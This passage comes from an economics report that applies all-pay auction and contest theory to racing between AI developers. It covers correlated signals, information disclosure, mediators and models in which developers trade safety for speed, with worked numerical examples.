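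A common value makes racing intensity easier to predict. As Chi and colleagues point out, upsets cost nothing when the prize is worth the same to everyone, because no developer is the wrong winner. The earlier accounting of effort and rents therefore reduces to

expected total effort = expected prize − expected total rents.

*Common-Value All-Pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2013) uses the same equation. Correlation between the developers' signals does not change the expected prize, so it can change average effort only through rents. Rents are never negative, because a developer can always spend nothing, so average effort cannot exceed the expected prize as long as developers judge the odds correctly.

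### Two noisy signals about one prize

In this section's example, the prize is worth 15 or 30 with equal odds, or 22.5 on average. Each of two developers receives a signal that is correct with probability p, and their errors are independent. The calculations with these values are this report's own, based on the named authors' theorems.

The rent of a developer with a high signal again depends on what it could gain by beating only low-signal rivals, compared with what a low-signal developer could gain in the same way. For a low-signal developer, the chance that the prize is 15 and the rival's signal is also low is p². The chance that the prize is 30 and both signals are wrong is (1 − p)². Beating a low-signal rival is therefore worth 15p² + 30(1 − p)². For a high-signal developer, a low-signal rival means that the two signals cancel out, which leaves an estimate of 22.5. This happens with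 probability 2p(1 − p), so beating such a rival is worth 45p(1 − p). The high-signal developer's rent is the larger of zero and the difference,

−90p² + 105p − 30 = 15(2p − 1)(2 − 3p).

The rent is positive only when p is between 1/2 and 2/3, and it peaks at 0.625 when p is 7/12. Each developer has a high signal half the time, so the two developers' expected rents add up to the same amount.

| Accuracy p | Chance that signals match | Average effort, low signal | Average effort, high signal | Rents | Racing intensity |
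|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.63 | 16.88 | 0 | 22.50 |
| 0.58 (7/12) | 0.51 | 5.16 | 16.72 | 0.63 | 21.88 |
| 0.67 (2/3) | 0.56 | 5.00 | 17.50 | 0 | 22.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 7.06 | 15.44 | 0 | 22.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.50 | 15.00 | 0 | 22.50 |

Racing intensity stays between 21.875 and 22.5. When 15 and 30 were private values, it ranged from 18.75 to 25 under positive correlation.

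Rents are small here because a developer can't learn much about the prize from its signal without also learning much about its rival. At p = 0.6, a high signal raises the developer's estimate of the prize to 24 and a low one reduces it to 21, a gap of only 3. A more accurate signal would widen the gap, but once p reaches 2/3, tougher competition cancels the whole advantage.

In the top row, the signals are almost worthless and the two estimates almost equal, yet a developer with a high signal spends three times as much as one with a low signal. Rentschler and Turocy found the same pattern in a version with more possible prizes and called it counterintuitive. A developer that faces a rival whose effort is spread evenly between 0 and 22.5 expects the same profit from any effort in that range. A tiny difference in beliefs is then enough to send optimists to the upper half of the range and pessimists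 to the lower half, so a large gap in spending is poor evidence of a large gap in beliefs. If the signals were completely worthless, the developers could just as well ignore them.

When p is above 2/3, pessimists sometimes outspend optimists. At p = 0.9, pessimists win about 21 per cent of the races in which the signals differ, though this doesn't change the prize's value.

With more than two signal levels, there may be more than one equilibrium, but total effort is often the same in all of them. Rentschler and Turocy describe two firms that race to mine asteroids using nearly the same public data, so their estimates are never more than one step apart. With three possible values for the prize, the contest has infinitely many equilibria, which differ in how the firms spread their lowest efforts. Rents are zero in all of them, so total effort equals the expected prize. *An Analysis of the Two-Bidder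 All-Pay Auction with Common Values* (2018) shows that when the prize is either high or low and signals are affiliated, each type earns the same in every symmetric equilibrium, so by the equation above, total effort is also the same.

### Accuracy and shared error

So far, raising p has done two things at once: it makes each signal more accurate, and it makes the signals match more often. Developers can also agree because they make the same mistakes. To separate the two, let each signal be correct with probability p as before, but let the signals match with any probability s of at least 1/2. Both are then correct with probability (s + 2p − 1)/2 and both wrong with probability (s − 2p + 1)/2. Chi and colleagues note that with two developers their result does not require independent errors, so the same comparison gives a rent equal to the larger of zero and

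15(1 + p − 3s).

The rent rises with the accuracy of the signals and falls three times as much for an equal increase in how often they match. At p = 0.6, developers with independent errors receive matching signals 52 per cent of the time, and the rent is 0.6. If they share enough errors to raise that to 53.3 per cent, the rent falls to zero. Average effort then stays at 22.5 even if they share more errors.

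At s = 1, both developers rely on the same forecast and know it, so neither has private information. Rentschler and Turocy point out that the model with a known prize also covers this case, because it makes no difference whether the developers know the value or only share an estimate based on the same evidence. If the forecast value is F, total effort therefore averages F.

This holds whether the forecast is right or wrong. If the prize turns out to be worth V, the developers together gain V − F on average. A forecast that is 10 too high therefore adds 10 to the industry's effort and leaves the developers with a joint loss of 10. No developer can correct the mistake by observing its rival, because the rival relies on the same forecast.

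Developers that know how often the forecast errs will discount it. If it is correct 70 per cent of the time, they value the prize at 25.5 when the forecast is 30 and at 19.5 when it is 15. The average of these values is 22.5 however accurate the forecast is, so accuracy has no effect on average effort. An optimistic bias that developers fail to discount raises average effort above the prize's true average value.

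Both developers could also rely on the same forecast, with each believing that the forecast is its own finding and that the rival has looked at separate evidence. The table compares this case with the others for signals that are correct 70 per cent of the time. Each cell gives average total effort, with the chance of that combination of signals in brackets.

| What the developers rely on | Both optimistic | One of each | Both pessimistic |
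|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 34.1 (29%) | 22.5 (42%) | 10.9 (29%) |
| One forecast, known to be shared | 25.5 (50%) | none | 19.5 (50%) |
| One forecast, mistaken for separate evidence | 34.1 (50%) | none | 10.9 (50%) |

Average effort is 22.5 in every row, but effort varies much more in some rows than in others. Developers that know they share a forecast also know that they are equally optimistic, so a change in the forecast moves their efforts only as far as it moves their estimate of the prize. Developers that believe their evidence is separate compete as if a high signal might put them ahead of a pessimistic rival, and their effort varies much more. If they are wrong and actually share a forecast, they never get the middle outcome in which one's optimism offsets the other's pessimism. When that forecast is wrong and the prize is worth only 15, they spend 34.1 on it. If AI developers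 draw on common forecasts, which a later section examines, the greater danger is that they all overspend at the same time, rather than that their average effort is higher.

### When one developer knows more

Einy and colleagues study two developers, one of which knows everything the other knows and more. They show that one can treat the better-informed developer as knowing the value of the prize and the other as knowing only how likely each value is.

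In the example where the prize is 15 or 30, the informed developer chooses its effort uniformly at random, between 0 and 7.5 when the prize is 15 and between 7.5 and 22.5 when it is 30. The uninformed developer does not know the prize, so it chooses from each range half the time. Before anyone learns the prize, the two developers' efforts have the same distribution.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Consider an effort level that the informed developer chooses only when the prize is worth v. If the uninformed developer exerts slightly more effort, its gain per extra unit is v times the overall density of the informed developer's effort at that level. If the informed developer exerts slightly more, its gain per extra unit is v times the density of the uninformed developer's effort. Both gains must equal the cost of a unit of effort, which is 1, so both densities are 1/v.

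Each developer therefore wins half the time and spends 9.375 on average, but their payoffs differ. The informed developer wins three-quarters of the races for a prize of 30 and a quarter of those for a prize of 15, so it earns 3.75 on average. The uninformed developer wins mostly when the prize is 15 and earns zero on average.

Total effort is only 18.75, a sixth less than the expected prize, even though the two developers would look evenly matched to an observer who saw only their budgets and victories. This shortfall is six times the largest that equally accurate private signals produced. Einy and colleagues prove that widening the information gap always raises the informed developer's payoff and lowers total effort. With a narrower gap, where the informed developer has a signal that is correct 70 per cent of the time and the other still knows only the odds, total effort is 21.

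Einy and colleagues show that when more than two developers can be ranked from best to worst informed, there is an equilibrium in which only the two best informed compete. A third developer cannot profit by joining, because the second-best informed developer knows at least as much and earns nothing in equilibrium. If the third had a profitable plan, the second could have followed it and earned at least as much.

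The result that both developers are equally likely to win depends on one being better informed than the other. *Common-value all-pay auctions with asymmetric information* (Einy, Goswami and colleagues, 2017) analyses contests in which neither is better informed overall, for example because each knows something the other does not. In the equilibria studied, both developers still have the same distribution of effort, but they win with different probabilities. This can happen because both developers' efforts vary with the state of the world.

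Whether the two developers are equally likely to win also depends on how decisive the contest is. *Common-value contests with asymmetric information* (Wärneryd, 2013) confirms that they win equally often in the all-pay contest, but finds that the uninformed developer wins more often in a large class of less decisive contests. *Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2014) finds that expected efforts remain equal in such contests and that better information still never lowers a developer's payoff relative to its rival's.

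When a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total effort (r = 1) and the prize is either 15 or 30, the uninformed developer always spends 5.46 and wins 51.5 per cent of the time. The informed developer spends 3.59 when the prize is 15 and 7.34 when it is 30. Each extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less than the one before, so a steady effort wins slightly more often than a variable one with the same average. Total effort averages 10.93, compared with 11.25 if both developers knew the prize or neither did. Wärneryd (2003), in *Information in conflicts*, proves that total effort in this kind of contest is lower whenever only one side is informed. The reduction is about 3 per cent in this example, compared with 17 per cent in the all-pay contest.

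*Information in Tullock Contests* (Aiche, Einy and colleagues, 2017) finds that in softer contests where all developers have the same information, making it more accurate can raise or lower effort, depending on how quickly the cost of additional effort increases. In the all-pay contest above, where each unit of effort costs the same, accuracy did not change average effort.

A limit on spending can turn better information into a disadvantage. In an example by Einy and colleagues, the prize is worth 1, 2 or 3 with equal odds and neither developer can spend more than 5/6, perhaps because it can't obtain more chips. The uninformed developer always spends the limit. The informed developer also spends the limit when the prize is 2 or 3, so the two tie. It stays out when the prize is 1, because a tie would then cost more than it was worth, and the uninformed developer wins alone and gains 1/6. On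 average, the uninformed developer earns 1/3 and the informed developer earns 5/18. Without the limit, the uninformed developer would earn 0 and the informed developer 4/9.

This limit also reduces total effort, from about 1.56 to 1.39, but a looser limit may not. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues show in *Common-value all-pay auctions with asymmetric information and bid caps* that a sufficiently high limit leaves expected total effort unchanged, even when it sometimes stops developers from exerting as much effort as they otherwise would.

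### More developers, one prize

With more than two developers, Chi and colleagues' condition has the same form. The high type earns a rent only if V_H(0)/V_L(0) is greater than p_L(0)/p_H(0), where 0 now means that none of the rivals has a high signal.

When the prize has a common value, adding developers eventually makes the condition fail. If one developer in a hundred has a high signal and the other ninety-nine have low signals, the high signal barely changes the prize's expected value. V_H(0)/V_L(0) therefore approaches 1 as the number of developers grows. The ratio p_L(0)/p_H(0) stays above 1 because a developer with a low signal is always more likely than one with a high signal to have only low-signal rivals. Chi and colleagues prove that rents are therefore zero beyond some number of developers.

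For the prize of 15 or 30 with independent errors, a high-signal developer among N earns a rent only as long as

(p/(1 − p))ᴺ⁻¹ < 2,

where 2 is the ratio of the two possible prizes. At p = 0.6, two developers satisfy the condition and a third removes the rent. At p = 0.55, the fifth developer removes it. Even at p = 0.51, where the signals are hardly better than coin tosses, there is no rent left once nineteen developers have entered.

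Entry has little effect on racing intensity in this case because there was little rent to remove. At p = 0.6, a third developer raises total effort from 21.9 to 22.5, and later entrants leave the average total unchanged but split it among more developers. Blocking entry would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the industry's average total spending if developers had equally good information and agreed on what the lead was worth to each of them.

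Better-informed developers may also deter others from entering. Wärneryd (2012), in *Multi-player contests with asymmetric information*, studies less decisive contests in which only some developers know the common value. All developers take part if the prize is certain to be worth something, but if it might be worth nothing, the uninformed ones all stay out once there are enough informed rivals.

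### More developers, private values

With private values, V_H(0)/V_L(0) stays the same however many developers enter, so whether rents disappear depends on how high p_L(0)/p_H(0) climbs.

Suppose the values are 15 and 30, and a hidden state of the world is equally likely to be good or bad. In the good state, each developer independently has a value of 30 with probability 0.7, and in the bad state with probability 0.3. The last column shows what total effort would be if the values were independent and equally likely.

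| Developers | p_L(0)/p_H(0) | Rent of a developer with value 30 | Racing intensity | Racing intensity, independent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 3.90 | 21.8 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 0.75 | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 0 | 28.1 | 25.3 |

The ratio of values is 2, so adding a fourth developer eliminates the rent. If values were independent, p_L(0)/p_H(0) would be 1 for any number of developers. In that case, a developer with a value of 30 would still earn 1.88 in a race among four.

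The ratio of p_L(0) to p_H(0) rises with entry because a large group with no high values is far more likely in the bad state. As the group grows, the ratio approaches the probability that a low-value developer gives the bad state divided by the probability that a high-value developer gives it. A developer with a value of 15 gives the bad state a probability of 0.7 and one with a value of 30 gives it 0.3, so the limit is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If the high value were more than 2.33 times the low one, developers with high values would always win, and they would keep some rent however many entered, though the amount would keep shrinking. The same would happen with values of 15 and 30 if the state affected them less and the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, because the ratio would then never exceed 1.5.

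Upsets still happen when the rent disappears. Chi and colleagues prove that the chance of a low-value winner stays above some positive level as the number of developers grows without limit. In the example, this chance approaches about 6 per cent, even though many developers then value the prize at 30. Nearly all of these upsets happen in the bad state. A developer with a value of 30 thinks the good state is more likely, expects many rivals with the same value and usually exerts almost no effort. A developer with a value of 15 thinks the bad state is more likely and is more willing to make a moderate effort, which occasionally wins.

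The upsets reduce the prize's average value to the winner by about 0.9, so total effort approaches 29.1, whereas the price in an ordinary auction with very many bidders would approach 30. Making losers pay therefore reduces the total in a race with many developers and strongly correlated private values, although it never did so in the previous section's two-developer comparison.

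## What happens when private information is disclosed or exchanged

So far, each developer has had to infer its rivals' values from its own. But a regulator might publish what it learns in audits, developers might brief one another, and staff who change employers take their knowledge with them. Developers may then race harder or ease off, depending on what they learn and whether their rivals know they have learned it.

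Take again the two developers that each value the prize at 15 or 30, with equal odds, and have the same value with probability s. Suppose someone publishes both values before either developer commits any effort. Two developers with values of 30 then spend 30 in total, two with values of 15 spend 15, and an unequal pair spends 11.25, as in the known-value contests of the first section. Expected total effort is

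30 · s/2 + 15 · s/2 + 11.25(1 − s) = 11.25(1 + s).

The table compares this with the earlier totals for private values. The calculations for values of 15 and 30, here and below, are this report's own.

| Chance s that values match | Effort, values private | Effort, values public | Rents, values private | Rents, values public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (1/3) | 12.50 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.50 | 18.75 | 16.88 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
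| 0.67 (2/3) | 25.00 | 18.75 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.82 | 23.42 | 20.48 | 0 | 2.70 |
| 1.00 | 22.50 | 22.50 | 0 | 0 |

When values are independent or positively correlated, disclosure lowers effort because unequal rivals find out that they are unequal. The weaker one then gives up half the time, and the stronger one no longer has to guard against a strong rival. At s = 1/2, an unequal pair's combined effort falls from 18.75 when values are private to 11.25 when they are public. The combined effort of two developers with values of 15 rises from 7.5 to 15, because neither has to fear a stronger rival any more. Unequal pairs are twice as common as pairs in which both values are 15, so overall effort falls.

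At s = 1/2, disclosure leaves rents unchanged. Effort falls only because the developer with the lower value wins a quarter of the races between unequal developers once both values are public. At s = 2/3, disclosure also restores rents that correlation had eliminated, and these account for 5 of the 6.25 by which effort falls. Disclosure's effect on effort shrinks to zero as s approaches 1, because each developer can then infer its rival's value from its own and disclosure adds no information.

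In the top row, where values are negatively correlated, disclosure raises effort. Two equal developers each expect an unequal rival, and they compete much harder when they learn that they are equal. This effect outweighs the opposing one whenever s is below 3/7.

*Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Affiliated Values* (Chen, Serena and Wang, 2019) proves the general result for two possible values and positive correlation. Full disclosure always raises developers' expected payoffs. It lowers expected total effort if affiliation is low or there are only two developers, but tends to raise it if affiliation is high and there are many developers.

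In the example from the end of the previous section, where a hidden state makes high values more or less common, the effect of disclosure depends on the number of developers. With four developers, disclosure cuts total effort from 28.1 to at most 23.6. With very many developers, it raises the total from about 29.1 to 30, because at least two of them almost certainly have a value of 30. Once those developers know this, their combined effort uses up the full 30, and developers with lower values no longer win.

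Chen and colleagues also show that disclosure has no effect on effort or payoffs if the low value is zero. A developer with a value of zero never competes, so a developer with a high value earns a rent only when it has no active rival. If values are public, it collects the whole prize in that case and nothing otherwise, and its average payoff is the same as when values are private.

Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information sharing in contests*, find that sharing information raises expected effort if the prize has a common value and lowers it if firms' values are independent. With a common value, average effort is below the prize's expected value only because firms earn rents from private information, and sharing removes those rents. If the informed developer in the common-value example published what it knew, total effort would rise from 18.75 to 22.5.

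Limits on spending can also reverse the effect. Chen and Serena (2023), in *Disclosure Policies in All-Pay Auctions with Bid Caps*, find that full disclosure yields more effort than full concealment when the cap on effort is neither very tight nor very loose. These results all concern what developers know about each other's values. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that total effort also increases when later contestants can see more of their rivals' past spending. The next section covers how disclosure affects safety.

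### Would developers share information voluntarily?

Kovenock and colleagues find that if each firm decides for itself whether to share its information, sharing is strictly dominated, so a firm does better to withhold its information whatever its rival does. This holds for both independent and common values.

Ding's formula gives the size of the loss. If two developers' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each earns 0.167 on average when both conceal their values. If only one reveals its value, it earns just 0.110. If both reveal, each earns 0.167 again, but either could raise its payoff to 0.227 by concealing its value. An industry-wide agreement to share is therefore possible, since it doesn't lower the developers' average payoffs, but it has to be binding. Kovenock and colleagues find that firms with a common value never make such an agreement.

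Correlation between players' types changes their incentive to share information. *Information Sharing Decisions in All-pay Auctions with Correlated Types* (Lu, Ma and Wang, 2023) models two players who commit to a disclosure policy before they learn their own types. Neither shares if the types are negatively correlated, but every equilibrium examined under positive correlation involves partial sharing. In one, one player always reveals its type and the other never does, while in another, both reveal with the same probability.

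The 15 and 30 example follows the same pattern. The table shows average payoffs for s = 2/3, where correlation is just high enough to eliminate the rents of developers that keep their information private.

| Policies | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conceal | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| A reveals, B conceals | 2.5 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Both reveal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 18.8 |

If A reveals a value of 30, a rival with a value of 15 gives up half the time, which earns A a rent of 5. If A reveals a value of 15, it earns nothing, as it would have anyway. A therefore gains by revealing when B conceals. B would then lose half of its payoff by revealing too, so it has no reason to do so. If both choose at random instead, each reveals half the time. When s = 1/3, a developer's payoff would fall from 7.5 to 5 if it alone revealed its value, so neither does.

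One-sided disclosure lowers total effort more than mutual disclosure does. A regulator that wanted to reduce spending in this example would need only one developer to disclose, and spending would be slightly higher if both did.

In these models, developers choose their policies before they know their values. In *Voluntary disclosure in asymmetric contests*, Ewerhart and Lareida (2023) study contestants that already hold verifiable evidence about themselves and compete in a less decisive contest. If the contest is uniformly asymmetric, with a clear favourite and a clear underdog, all private information is revealed. For instance, the weakest type of underdog discloses its type so that the favourite will reduce its effort.

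### What an outsider could announce

An evaluator that has seen both developers' values could publish everything or nothing, but it could also announce only some facts, or make an announcement only some of the time. The developers know the rule it follows, so they also learn something when it announces nothing.

Kuang, Zhao and Zheng (2018), in *Information Design in Simultaneous All-Pay Auction Contests*, find which public message maximises expected effort when two developers have correlated values. On average, total effort cannot exceed the higher of the two values, and it reaches that limit only if the developer with the higher value always wins and neither developer earns a rent. Kuang and colleagues use the term "ridge" for the set of beliefs under which both conditions hold. In the example, the ridge includes s = 1 and s = 2/3, the point where rents have just vanished and the developer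 with the lower value has not yet begun to win.

The best message moves developers' beliefs onto the ridge as often as possible. Suppose s = 0.82. The evaluator can announce "your values match" in 56 per cent of the races where they match, and stay silent otherwise. Developers that hear nothing put the chance of a match at 2/3 and spend 25 on average. Those that hear the announcement know each other's values and spend 22.5 on average. Average total spending across all races rises from 23.42 to 23.85, the highest it can reach.

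When the correlation is weak or negative, the optimal message sometimes reveals that the developers do not both have high values. For independent values, the evaluator can announce "your values differ" in half of the races where they do. Total effort in those races drops to 11.25. In all other races, the lack of an announcement makes it more likely that the values match, and total effort averages 25. The average across all races therefore rises from 18.75 to 21.56. A partly informative message can thus increase effort even when full disclosure would reduce it.

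An evaluator can also choose what to disclose to reduce spending. *Ranking Disclosure Policies in All-Pay Auctions* (Lu, Ma and Wang, 2018) compares four policies for two players with independent values: disclose everything, disclose nothing, disclose only if both values are high, or disclose only if both are low. The last gives the players the highest payoffs, and *Information Disclosure in Contests* (Chen, 2019) proves that no public message can give them more.

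Suppose the evaluator follows that policy in the example, with s = 1/2. A developer with a value of 15 that hears no announcement knows that its rival has a value of 30, so it gives up. A developer with a value of 30 never hears an announcement, so it learns nothing and chooses its effort uniformly at random between 0 and 15. The developer with the higher value always wins. Total effort averages 11.25, compared with 18.75 under concealment and 16.88 under full disclosure.

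The best disclosure policy depends on how decisive the contest is, meaning how reliably the contestant who exerts more effort wins. For a less decisive contest, Serena finds that the policy that produces the most effort is to disclose the contestants' types when both are high and conceal them otherwise. Full disclosure also produces more effort than full concealment in that contest if high types are more likely than low ones.

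An outsider may know only about the conditions that all developers share. *Optimal Disclosure of Value Distribution Information in All-pay Auctions* (Lu and Wang, 2019) studies public messages about shared conditions that developers can't observe and that make their values correlated. Such a message weakens the correlation, because developers that know the conditions learn nothing more about their rivals from their own values. If effort already always rises with value, any such message lowers total effort or leaves it unchanged. An imprecise message raises effort if the correlation is strong enough that a developer with a lower value sometimes beats one with a higher value.

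In one example, each developer has a 90 per cent chance of having a value of 30 in a good state and a 10 per cent chance in a bad one, so values match 82 per cent of the time. A market report that revealed the state exactly would lower total effort from 23.42 to 21.15. A vaguer report that left developers either 98 or 13 per cent sure the state was good would raise total effort to 23.85. A regulator that wanted to reduce effort in this race would therefore have to publish a precise report.

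### Private signals about a rival

Developers may also learn about each other without an announcement. A researcher who changes employers can describe the former employer's plans, and an intruder can copy a developer's files. The developer that receives such information does not know whether it is accurate, and its rival does not know how much has leaked.

Chen models this with two players whose values are independent. Each receives a private signal about the other's value that is correct with probability q. The signals are uninformative at q = 1/2 and fully reveal both values at q = 1. When q is between 1/2 and 1, each player has one of four types, defined by its own value and the signal it received about its rival's.

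If the signals are noisy enough, a developer with the higher value always exerts more effort. With values of 15 and 30, this requires the signals' accuracy, q, to be at most 2/3. In that case, a developer with a value of 30 increases its effort when it hears that its rival is strong, while one with a value of 15 nearly gives up. With more accurate signals, both types behave identically after hearing that their rival is weak, so the weaker developer sometimes wins.

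Chen proves that private signals always lower expected total effort, and that imperfect signals also raise both players' payoffs. His worked example uses values of 1 and 2, and it scales directly to values of 15 and 30 with equal odds.

| Accuracy q of the private signals | Average payoff of each developer | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.75 | 18.75 |
| 0.65 | 4.59 | 17.06 |
| Just above 0.67 (2/3) | 4.58 | 16.25 |
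| 1.00 | 3.75 | 16.88 |

Effort drops suddenly when q passes 2/3, because that is where upsets begin.

Even a developer with a value of 15 earns something on average when signals are private, which it never does when they are public. Suppose both developers have a value of 15, but one has wrongly heard that its rival is strong. It holds back, and the other, which has been correctly informed, wins with little effort. If the signals were public, both would have heard the same thing.

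*Spying in Contests* (Chen 2017), an earlier paper, lets players choose how much to spend on signals about their rivals and finds that both are better off even after paying for them. A developer can also benefit from being spied on, because knowing roughly what its rival has learned helps it predict what the rival will do. If each player could instead commit to sending the other a noisy signal about itself, both would be better off if both disclosed some information. But in every equilibrium at least one player discloses nothing, because a player gains by making its own signal noisier, which discourages an equally strong rival.

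Leaks therefore make this kind of race less intense, however accurate they are, while a public announcement can make it more or less intense. When both developers know that the other has heard the announcement, both can respond by competing harder. Either kind of disclosure can give developers the higher payoff. With values of 15 and 30, the best public message gives each developer 7.5, well above the payoff from any private signal. With equally likely values of 1 and 100, Chen calculates that private signals with 70 per cent accuracy give each developer 27.8, whereas no public message gives more than 25.

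In Chen's model, players learn nothing about their rivals from their own values. If values were correlated, a developer could already infer something about its rivals from its own value, so a leak would add less information. Chen's theorem does not cover that case.

### Coordination through a mediator

Developers could try to slow the race by talking before they choose their budgets, even if nothing they say is binding or verifiable. In *Correlated equilibria and communication equilibria in all-pay auctions*, Pavlov (2023) asks how much such talk could achieve. He imagines a trusted mediator that privately recommends an effort to each developer. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if each developer finds it best to follow its own when the others follow theirs. In a communication equilibrium, developers first report their private values to the mediator and must also find it best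 to report truthfully. Such a mediator could arrange any outcome that developers could reach by talking among themselves.

With two developers whose values are known, the mediator cannot change either one's expected payoff. To prove this, Pavlov replaces developer A's payoff with

(A's chance of winning) − x_A/v_A + x_B/v_B − 1/2,

where x and v are each developer's effort and value, and does the same for B. This divides A's payoff by a constant and adds terms that A cannot influence, so A's best choices stay the same. The two new payoffs always sum to zero. In a two-player game of that kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees it the equilibrium payoff, so neither will accept less and there is nothing extra to share out.

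The result extends to two developers with independent private values. A developer can protect itself by reporting a value drawn at random from the known odds and then ignoring the recommendation. Pavlov leaves open whether the result holds for correlated values, because the equivalent precaution is unclear when a developer's own value is evidence about its rival's.

A mediator can help two equal developers if there is a minimum effort below which nobody can win, as when a training run has to reach a certain size to be competitive. Suppose both value the prize at 1 and the minimum is 1/2. Without a mediator, neither earns anything on average. In Pavlov's scheme, the mediator makes sure at least one developer competes, and it sometimes tells A to exert only the minimum effort when B stays out. A then earns 1/8 on average, and B still earns nothing.

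With three or more equal developers, a mediator can help even without a minimum. In Pavlov's example, three developers each value the prize at 1. The mediator picks two at random to compete and tells the third to spend nothing. In 2 races out of 13, it also tells one of the chosen pair to spend nothing. A developer told to spend nothing cannot tell whether it was one of the pair, but it is 87 per cent likely to have been left out, in which case it would probably face two active rivals, so it complies. When two developers are told to spend nothing, the remaining one wins without an active rival. Total effort averages 0.85 instead of 1.

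These savings persist as more developers join. As the number of developers grows without limit, the best scheme Pavlov constructs still leaves them with two-ninths of the prize in total.

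## Models of AI races in which speed costs safety

In the contests described so far, developers compete only by spending resources. An AI developer can also gain speed by cutting back on safety work, and if its system then causes a disaster, its rivals suffer too. Most models of AI races leave out budgets and predict how much safety developers give up for speed.

### Who enters

Naudé and Dimitri (2020) stay closest to the earlier contests. They model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can apply human-like intelligence to any problem. Every team pays for its investment, but the team that invests most is not certain to win, and perhaps nobody succeeds. If team i invests xᵢ and its rival invests xⱼ, team i succeeds with probability

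aᵢ · xᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ),

where aᵢ is the best chance its technology allows and bᵢ measures how hard the research is. Success is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs cᵢ.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that a team maximises its chance of success, not its profit, as long as it expects to break even. With two teams, team i breaks even when their combined investment reaches aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ, its "competition coefficient", so it invests up to that total. The team with the higher coefficient pushes the total past the other's break-even point, so the other stays out. With more teams, only those with the highest coefficient invest.

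A race with more entrants can be less intense. Suppose a = 0.4 and b = 2 for both teams, and one pays 0.05 per unit while the other pays 0.08. Their coefficients are 6 and 3. The team with lower costs invests 6, the other stays out, and the chance of success is 30 per cent. If the first team maximised profit instead, it would invest only 1.875, the other would enter and invest 1.125, and the chance that either succeeded would drop to 24 per cent.

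An intermediate prize, for an advanced system that falls short of AGI, raises investment because teams that fail to reach AGI can still win something. If the prize is worth 0.2 and a team has at best a 50 per cent chance of winning it, the stronger team invests 8 instead of 6, and its chance of reaching AGI rises to 32 per cent. Naudé and Dimitri nevertheless recommend that governments offer such prizes, through procurement contracts that require safe design. Nothing in the model makes the extra investment safer, because teams don't make decisions about safety. They also propose taxing the winner, at a higher rate if its system is less friendly, which would make the race less attractive. In the example, a tax above 75 per cent would keep both teams out.

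The prediction of a single entrant depends on the assumption that each team knows every coefficient. A team that could only estimate its rivals' coefficients would not know whether there was room for it to enter.

### When the higher score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which choosing more safety makes a developer less likely to win. Each developer has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. (In the earlier examples, s was the chance that two values match.) Its score is x − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

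A disaster gives every developer a payoff of 0. If the system works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a developer doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and μ. A high μ means capability differences are large compared with what a developer can gain by cutting corners.

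The developer with the highest score wins for certain, as in an all-pay contest, but a losing developer suffers no loss from the safety it gave up, because nobody uses its system. In that respect the race resembles an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays. This will matter once capabilities are correlated.

Take two developers that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − gap, where the gap is the difference in capability. Winning would then be worth s − gap to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose as long as

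s − gap ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ gap/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the lead, which is the smaller of 1 and gap/e. With e = 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, its system has a 50% chance of being safe. If there is no gap, it chooses zero safety.

If each developer knows only its own capability, a more capable one can choose more safety. Suppose both set safety s = kx, where x is their own capability. A developer that lowers its safety by a small amount ε overtakes rivals whose capability exceeds its own by up to ε/(1 − k), and its rival is in that range with probability ε/((1 − k)μ). Such a rival has nearly the same safety, so beating it raises the developer's payoff by s − (1 − e)s = e·s, for an expected gain of e·s·ε/((1 − k)μ). The expected loss from lower safety is ε times the probability of winning, x/μ. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives k = 1/(1 + e), so safety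 is x/(1 + e) until it reaches 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider developers that don't even know their own capability, as when nobody can tell which line of research will work. Each then wins half the time, and the same comparison gives safety of μ/(2e), again capped at 1. The table applies their formulas to two developers.

| Enmity e | Range μ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
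|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases with what teams know about each other, but they acknowledge exceptions like the third row. Public knowledge is dangerous when two developers are close in capability. With private knowledge, only weak developers take large risks, so the danger arises when both are weak. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak shrinks faster than the chance that they are close, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in the second and fourth rows.

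Adding developers always increases the risk when no developer knows any capability or when every developer knows all of them. When each knows only its own, the effect depends on μ. With e = 0.5, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent at μ = 1. At μ = 4, it lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the most capable of five developers is seldom weak.

### When luck matters too

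Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep these payoffs and the independent, uniform capabilities but let the lower score win sometimes. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first developer wins with probability

exp(m·k₁)/(exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

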